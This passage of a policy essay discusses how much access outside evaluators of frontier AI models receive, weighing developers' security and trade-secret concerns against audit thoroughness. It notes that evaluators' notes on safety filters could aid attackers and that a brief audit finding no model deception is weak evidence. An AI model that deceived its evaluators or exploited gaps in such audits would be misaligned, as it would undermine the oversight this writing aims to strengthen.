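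Owners have good reasons to be careful about deeper access, which can expose trade secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that evaluators' notes on how a safety filter works could help attackers if they leaked, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

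The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says that outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems better. This is true, but outsiders know less partly because developers tell them less, so their lack of knowledge isn't a good reason to restrict their access.

Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor may be less of a risk than an employee, since developers regularly hire each other's employees. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules. Developers also have a less defensible reason to refuse access, because a thorough audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits. When a developer cites security, outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

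Apollo proposes a rule that would make this easier to judge. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary. The developer could still keep the weights sealed, but if its own evaluators used activations, it would have to explain why outside evaluators didn't need them.

Security is also becoming a weaker excuse for refusing all internal access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make that access possible. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what developers use.

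Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can give the public false confidence. They want auditors to disclose their access and methods. A finding of no deception is much weaker evidence after a week of text queries than after a month of tests on the model's activations, and readers can't tell which tests were done unless the evaluator says so.
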